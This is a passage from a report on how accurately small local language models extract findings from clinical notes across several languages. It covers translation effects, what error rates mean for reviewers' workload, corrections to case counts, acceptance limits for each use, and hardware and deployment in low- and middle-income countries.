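Phi-4 did almost as well as a model five times its size, but scores dropped steeply below about 9 billion parameters, and Gemma 2 2B could not produce readable answers. The best models were excellent at copying measurements such as tumour size but very poor at marking individual words. The trained encoder led because of the four word-marking tasks and one task with vague criteria. Without those five, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.858 and the encoder 0.814.

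Llama-3.2-3B was nearly useless on the Dutch reports but had a median recall of 0.84 on the Persian calls. In the Persian study, the model received English translations and three examples and had to answer only yes or no, so the two results are compatible. A 3-billion-parameter model may work for simple questions about English text but fail on specialist reports in another language.

### Why translation helped in one study and hurt in the other

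The apparent benefit of translation in the Persian study comes from one model, Aya-expanse-8B, which processed the calls both in Persian and in its own English translation. With translation, its median recall rose from 0.893 to 0.901, but precision fell from 0.672 to 0.625. F1 was higher in Persian for seven of the 13 items, including pain and fever, but much higher in English for insurance problems.

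Even the small gain in recall may have little to do with better understanding. For a typical item, Aya gave no usable answer on 38 calls in Persian and 28 in English, and Ghaffarzadeh-Esfahani and colleagues counted these as "no". If these failures were equally common in calls with and without the complaint, recall on the readable Persian answers was 0.893 / (1 − 38/1,221), or 0.922. With the same recall on the readable English answers, overall English recall would be 0.922 × (1 − 28/1,221), or 0.901, which is the published figure. The calculation is rough because it uses medians, but it suggests that translation mainly helped Aya answer in the required format. Constrained decoding might achieve that without translation.

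In the Dutch study, all three models lost far more from translation than Aya gained. A model has to understand Dutch to translate it, so translation can't remove a weakness in Dutch. It can add mistakes, which the extraction step then treats as part of the report. Pathology and radiology reports also use many exact terms, and a slightly wrong English word can change the answer. Loose paraphrase is less likely to do so with callers' complaints. Aya's developers designed it for many languages, which probably made it a better translator than Llama-3.1-8B.

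The word-marking tasks explain only a little of the loss after translation. They require labels on the original Dutch words, which a translation no longer contains. But no model scored above 0.47 on any of these four tasks before translation, so scoring zero on all of them would lower the average over 28 tasks by at most 0.07, while Llama-3.1-8B's average fell by 0.25.

Translation can also introduce false findings before extraction begins. In the Lausanne study, clinicians checked each model's English translations of 20 French letters. They found invented content in none of Mistral Small's translations, one of Llama 3.1's and 11 of Meditron3-Phi4's.

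A clinic should start with its notes in their original language and try translation only if the results are poor, testing both on the same labelled notes. If it does translate, it needs to keep the original beside the translation. A quotation check against the English text can confirm only that a finding is in the translation, so someone who reads both languages has to check that it is also in the original.

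Clinical notes differ between countries in more than language. *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing* (Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues, 2026) tested four small medical encoders on 200 real notes from a Pakistani hospital network, labelled by six clinical experts. When extracting problems, tests and treatments, encoders trained on American notes had F1 scores of 0.84–0.87 on other American notes but only 0.58–0.71 on the Pakistani ones. After training on 120 local notes, they reached 0.78–0.83. These encoders have fewer than 400 million parameters and don't follow prompts, so the drop may be a different size for small language models. The result is still a good reason not to assume that a model's error rate on American notes will hold in Pakistan.

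### From error rates to workload

Recall and specificity alone don't determine how much checking a model creates. That also depends on prevalence, the share of records that contain the finding. Precision, which medical papers often call positive predictive value, follows from all three:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Llama-3.1-8B had a median recall of 0.909 and a median specificity of 0.958 in the Persian study. If 50 of 1,000 records contain a complaint, a model with these rates would find about 45 of them (0.909 × 50) and miss 5. It would also falsely flag about 40 of the other 950 records (0.042 × 950). Only about 53% of its flags would be right, although both error rates are below 10%. The table applies the same rates to rarer and more common complaints.

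| Records with the complaint, per 1,000 | Found | Missed | Falsely flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 42 | 18% |
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 40 | 53% |
| 200 | 182 | 18 | 34 | 84% |

The number of false flags barely changes from row to row, because most records in each lack the complaint. A clinic can't reduce false flags by choosing rare findings to extract.

The next table compares models using their median rates from the same study, keeping the complaint's frequency at 50 in 1,000. These medians can come from different items, so the numbers are illustrations rather than results.

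| Model | Found | Missed | Falsely flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45 | 5 | 40 | 53% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42 | 8 | 47 | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41 | 9 | 12 | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37 | 13 | 17 | 68% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 31 | 19 | 13 | 70% |

If checking a flag takes two minutes, Llama-3.1-8B's 85 flags take almost three hours and Qwen2.5-7B's 53 take less than two. With Llama, reviewers spend about an hour more and find four or five more patients. That is worth the time if the complaint is a seizure, but perhaps not if it is a question about insurance. Gemma 3 1B gives reviewers little to check, mainly because it misses more than a third of the patients.

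Some small models produce far more work than this. Martin and colleagues found a precision of 0.4 for Llama 3.2 3B, which means staff would reject three flags for every two they kept.

The burden also grows with the length of the form. If all 13 items had a prevalence of 5% and Llama-3.1-8B's errors were independent, about 41% of records would contain at least one false finding.

### Counting cases

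With these error rates, a researcher who simply counted flags would report 85 cases where there were 50. Knowing the model's error rates, the researcher can correct the total:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Here the flagged share is 0.0854, which gives 0.0434 / 0.867, or 5%. The correction works for the total even though nobody knows which flags are wrong. For rare findings, however, a small error in the specificity can change the result substantially. If the specificity is really 0.948 and the researcher uses 0.958, the corrected count is 61 instead of 50. Even 1,000 labelled notes without the complaint would leave a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points on the specificity, enough to cause an error of that size.

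For a rare finding, it is safer to have a person read the 85 flagged records. This leaves 45 confirmed cases, which the researcher divides by the recall of 0.909 to estimate a total of 50. If there are 50 cases but the recall is really 0.85, the model flags about 43 of them, and dividing by 0.909 gives 47. A six-point error in the recall therefore changes the estimate by only three cases.

A fairly high miss rate is acceptable for counting cases as long as it is the same in every group the study compares. Suppose two clinics each have 50 cases in 1,000 records, and the model finds 95% of them at one clinic and 80% at the other because the staff write differently. After review, the first clinic appears to have 19% more cases. A study across hospitals, years or languages therefore needs a recall estimate for each hospital, year or language.

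The evidence for using small models is strongest in research, since fine-tuning allowed them to match a second human annotator in Liu and colleagues' study. Research use also brings obligations beyond accuracy. In September 2026, WHO (2026) published recommendations on how ethics committees should review and oversee health research that involves AI.

### Flagging records for a clinician

When a clinician reads every flagged record, a false flag takes a few minutes to check. A miss can do much more harm, depending on what happens to the unflagged records. If nurses still read every call and the model only moves urgent ones to the top of the pile, they will reach a seizure call the model missed in its usual turn. If they read only the flagged calls, nobody will see it. A recall of 0.909 could be an improvement in the first arrangement and unacceptable in the second.

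Precision still matters here because people stop paying attention to alarms that are usually false. They can also trust a system too much. Down To Earth's *Rapid adoption of AI-driven models underscores need to weigh out their benefits* describes a WHO warning about "automation bias", in which professionals and patients overlook errors. Showing the relevant line of the note beside each flag helps with both problems.

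A hospital in Seoul provides an example of extraction with partial review by clinicians. Kim, Kim and Choi (2026), in *End-to-End Pipeline Integrating Local Small Language Models and Machine Learning*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 450 labelled Korean records and tested it on 1,166 real records of suspected stroke. Two clinicians made the reference labels. The model alone was 64.9% accurate. Accuracy rose to 74.8% after simple rules checked the output, to 86.0% after the model reread the passages most relevant to each answer, and to 97.0% after clinicians reviewed 289 records (24.8% of the total). The paper doesn't give the model's sampling temperature.

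The reviewers found errors in 76 of the 1,166 records. Correcting those could raise accuracy by at most 6.5 percentage points, but accuracy rose by 11 in the last step, from 86.0% to 97.0%. The researchers also used the corrections to train the model further, which may account for the rest. If so, the 97.0% was measured partly on records the model had learned from. The 86.0% is a better guide to how accurate the automatic part is.

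The software's flags were useful. Of the 107 records it flagged, 69 contained an error, compared with 7 of 182 records picked at random from the rest. Kim and colleagues expect clinicians to review only 8–9% of records in routine use. A clinic that did this would avoid most of the reading but leave errors in about one in 26 unflagged records.

### Writing to the record without review

An unreviewed entry in a patient's record reaches people who don't know that a model wrote it. In the example with 50 cases, the records of 40 patients would list a complaint they never had. For the five missed patients, a later reader might take the blank to mean that someone had asked about the complaint and the patient had said no.

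For 99% of the entries to be right at a prevalence of 5% and a recall of 0.909, the model would need a specificity of 99.95%. It could make only one false entry for every 99 true ones, or about 0.46 per 950 records without the complaint. The highest median specificity of any model in the Persian study was 98.7%.

Relying on a model to assign diagnostic codes is riskier still. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information*, Hartnett, Huang and colleagues (2026) had local models turn synthetic doctors' notes into the diagnostic codes used for billing. With a strict output form, nearly all the answers had the right format, but models of 7 to 20 billion parameters often chose the wrong code. They concluded that unsupervised coding on local machines was not yet reliable and recommended keeping a person involved.

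A clinic can move gradually towards accepting entries without review, starting by having a person confirm every entry and log the corrections. If 300 consecutive entries for one item, such as hypertension, need no correction, the share of false entries for that item is probably below 1%. This check takes no extra labelling, but it can't reveal findings the model missed, and it fails if reviewers confirm entries without reading the notes. Allergies and current medications are poor candidates for unreviewed entry even after 300 correct entries, because a single wrong one can lead directly to a harmful prescription.

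No guideline sets acceptance limits for these uses. The limits below are reasonable starting points, which a clinic can tighten or relax depending on how much harm an error would do.

| Use | Recall | False findings | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting cases for research | About 80%, if measured and similar in every group | Any rate that staff can review or the study can correct for | Every flag for a rare finding, a labelled sample for a common one |
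| Flagging, with all records still read | Any rate that improves on the usual order | At least one flag in three correct | Every flag |
| Flagging, with other records left unread | At least 95%, and higher for emergencies | At least one flag in three correct | Every flag, plus regular samples of the other records |
| Writing to the record unreviewed | At least 95% | At least 99% of entries correct, for each item separately | A regular audit after a period of full review |

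Llama-3.1-8B's results on the Persian calls would meet the limits in the first two rows for most items, but would not meet those in either of the last two. The limits apply to the lower end of the confidence interval, so meeting them depends on both the score and the number of labelled notes.

### Machine, speed and upkeep

A clinic's hardware affects which model it chooses more than what it uses the model for. In the Dutch study, every model below 15 billion parameters could run at 4 bits on a consumer graphics card with 12 GB of memory. Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, scored 0.751, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.588. A clinic with such a card and non-English notes should therefore try a 14-billion-parameter model before a smaller one.

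Old graphics cards may not support bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which developers release many models. The three cards in Lausanne had 24 GB each but lacked this support, so the software converted the parameters to 32 bits, which doubled their size. At that precision a 24-billion-parameter model needs 96 GB, more than the 72 GB on all three cards, so part of it had to run from the computer's slower main memory. The researchers had avoided quantisation because it might have affected the results. A clinic doesn't have that reason to avoid it, and the 4-bit version of the same model would fit on one of these cards.

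Many clinics have no graphics card. For this reason, *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) tested models of 2 to 7 billion parameters on ordinary processors, though on medical questions rather than extraction. Without a graphics card, speed can limit how many notes a clinic can process. The Seoul system took 8.3 seconds per record on an Apple workstation with 64 GB of memory, so 200 records a day would take less than half an hour. The Llama models that Elvas and Carvalho ran on a laptop took 1.5 to 6 minutes per report, so 200 reports would take 5 to 20 hours. The slowest model would therefore need most of a day to process one day's reports.

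Language also affects speed. Korean notes in the Seoul study needed 1.14 tokens per character, about two to three times the researchers' figure for English, so a Korean note takes longer to process and uses more memory than an English note of the same length.

Someone has to maintain the system after installation. In Seoul, the team logged every correction it used for training and saved a copy of the model before each update, so it could revert if performance fell. Kim and colleagues also warn that their rules and thresholds would need adjusting at another hospital. The same applies within one hospital when a department adopts a new template or new doctors bring their own abbreviations. In the Seoul notes, for example, "CA" could mean cancer or cardiac arrest.

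A clinic can detect changes in the software by rerunning the model on old notes, but to detect changes in how people write, it needs to label recent notes, perhaps 50 every few months. Between checks, it can track how often the model reports each finding and how often its answers fail to parse. A sudden rise in reported coughs may come from an outbreak or from a new template that lists cough as a question, and reading ten of the notes is usually enough to tell which.

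Testing a model may take a small project more time than the model saves. If two people each label 300 notes for the test, they have done 600 readings before the model produces anything useful. A clinic that wants data from 500 old notes would do better to have people read them. Using a model starts to make sense with several thousand notes, or with a steady stream of new ones.

### Evidence from low- and middle-income countries

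The Lausanne hospital is wealthy but has limited computing. It had thousands of annotated documents, its own data scientists, and clinicians who could rate the output, while a rural clinic may have none of these. Its results are useful evidence about old hardware and French notes, but weak evidence about places that are also short of staff and money.

Extraction tests of small models have used stored text from several middle-income countries, including the Persian calls, the cancer reports from Kolkata and the chief complaints from Wuhan. No published trial appears to have tested a small model in the daily work of a clinic in a low- or middle-income country, so nobody has measured whether staff there have time to check the flags or whether patients benefit.

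The systems closest to use do something other than extract findings from notes. *Aletheia* (2026), an offline system from Uganda built on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, suggests diagnoses. In July 2026, two clinicians among its developers were still testing it, and a study of more than 500 patients was being planned. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) studied a tool that advises primary care staff in Kenya. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with Kenyan clinicians on 507 written cases. These studies don't show how reliably a model extracts findings, because a model can give good advice about a short written case and still miss drugs when listing those in a note. PATH's *Global Learning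 Agenda on Clinical Decision Support Systems* notes that much less is known about frontline clinicians' experience of AI in these countries than in richer ones.

International guidance is mostly about policy. WHO's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024) covers large general-purpose models. According to UN Innovation Network's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health*, it recommends, among other things, that governments provide public computing power and data sets to developers who accept ethical conditions. That could help a clinic that has neither, but the clinic would still have to decide what miss rate to accept.

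In July 2026, WHO and two other UN agencies launched joint guidelines on AI in health. The guidelines are not binding and deal largely with intellectual property, according to Health Policy Watch's *As Artificial Intelligence Drives Health Innovations, UN Agencies Launch Joint Strategic Guidelines*. At the launch event, WHO's Alain Labrique warned that imported models are often trained on populations in high-income countries that don't represent the patients the models will serve. Joyce Nabende of Makerere University in Uganda called for models that work offline and on limited devices, which small open-weight models already do. Addressing Labrique's concern is harder because it takes local notes and local people to label them.
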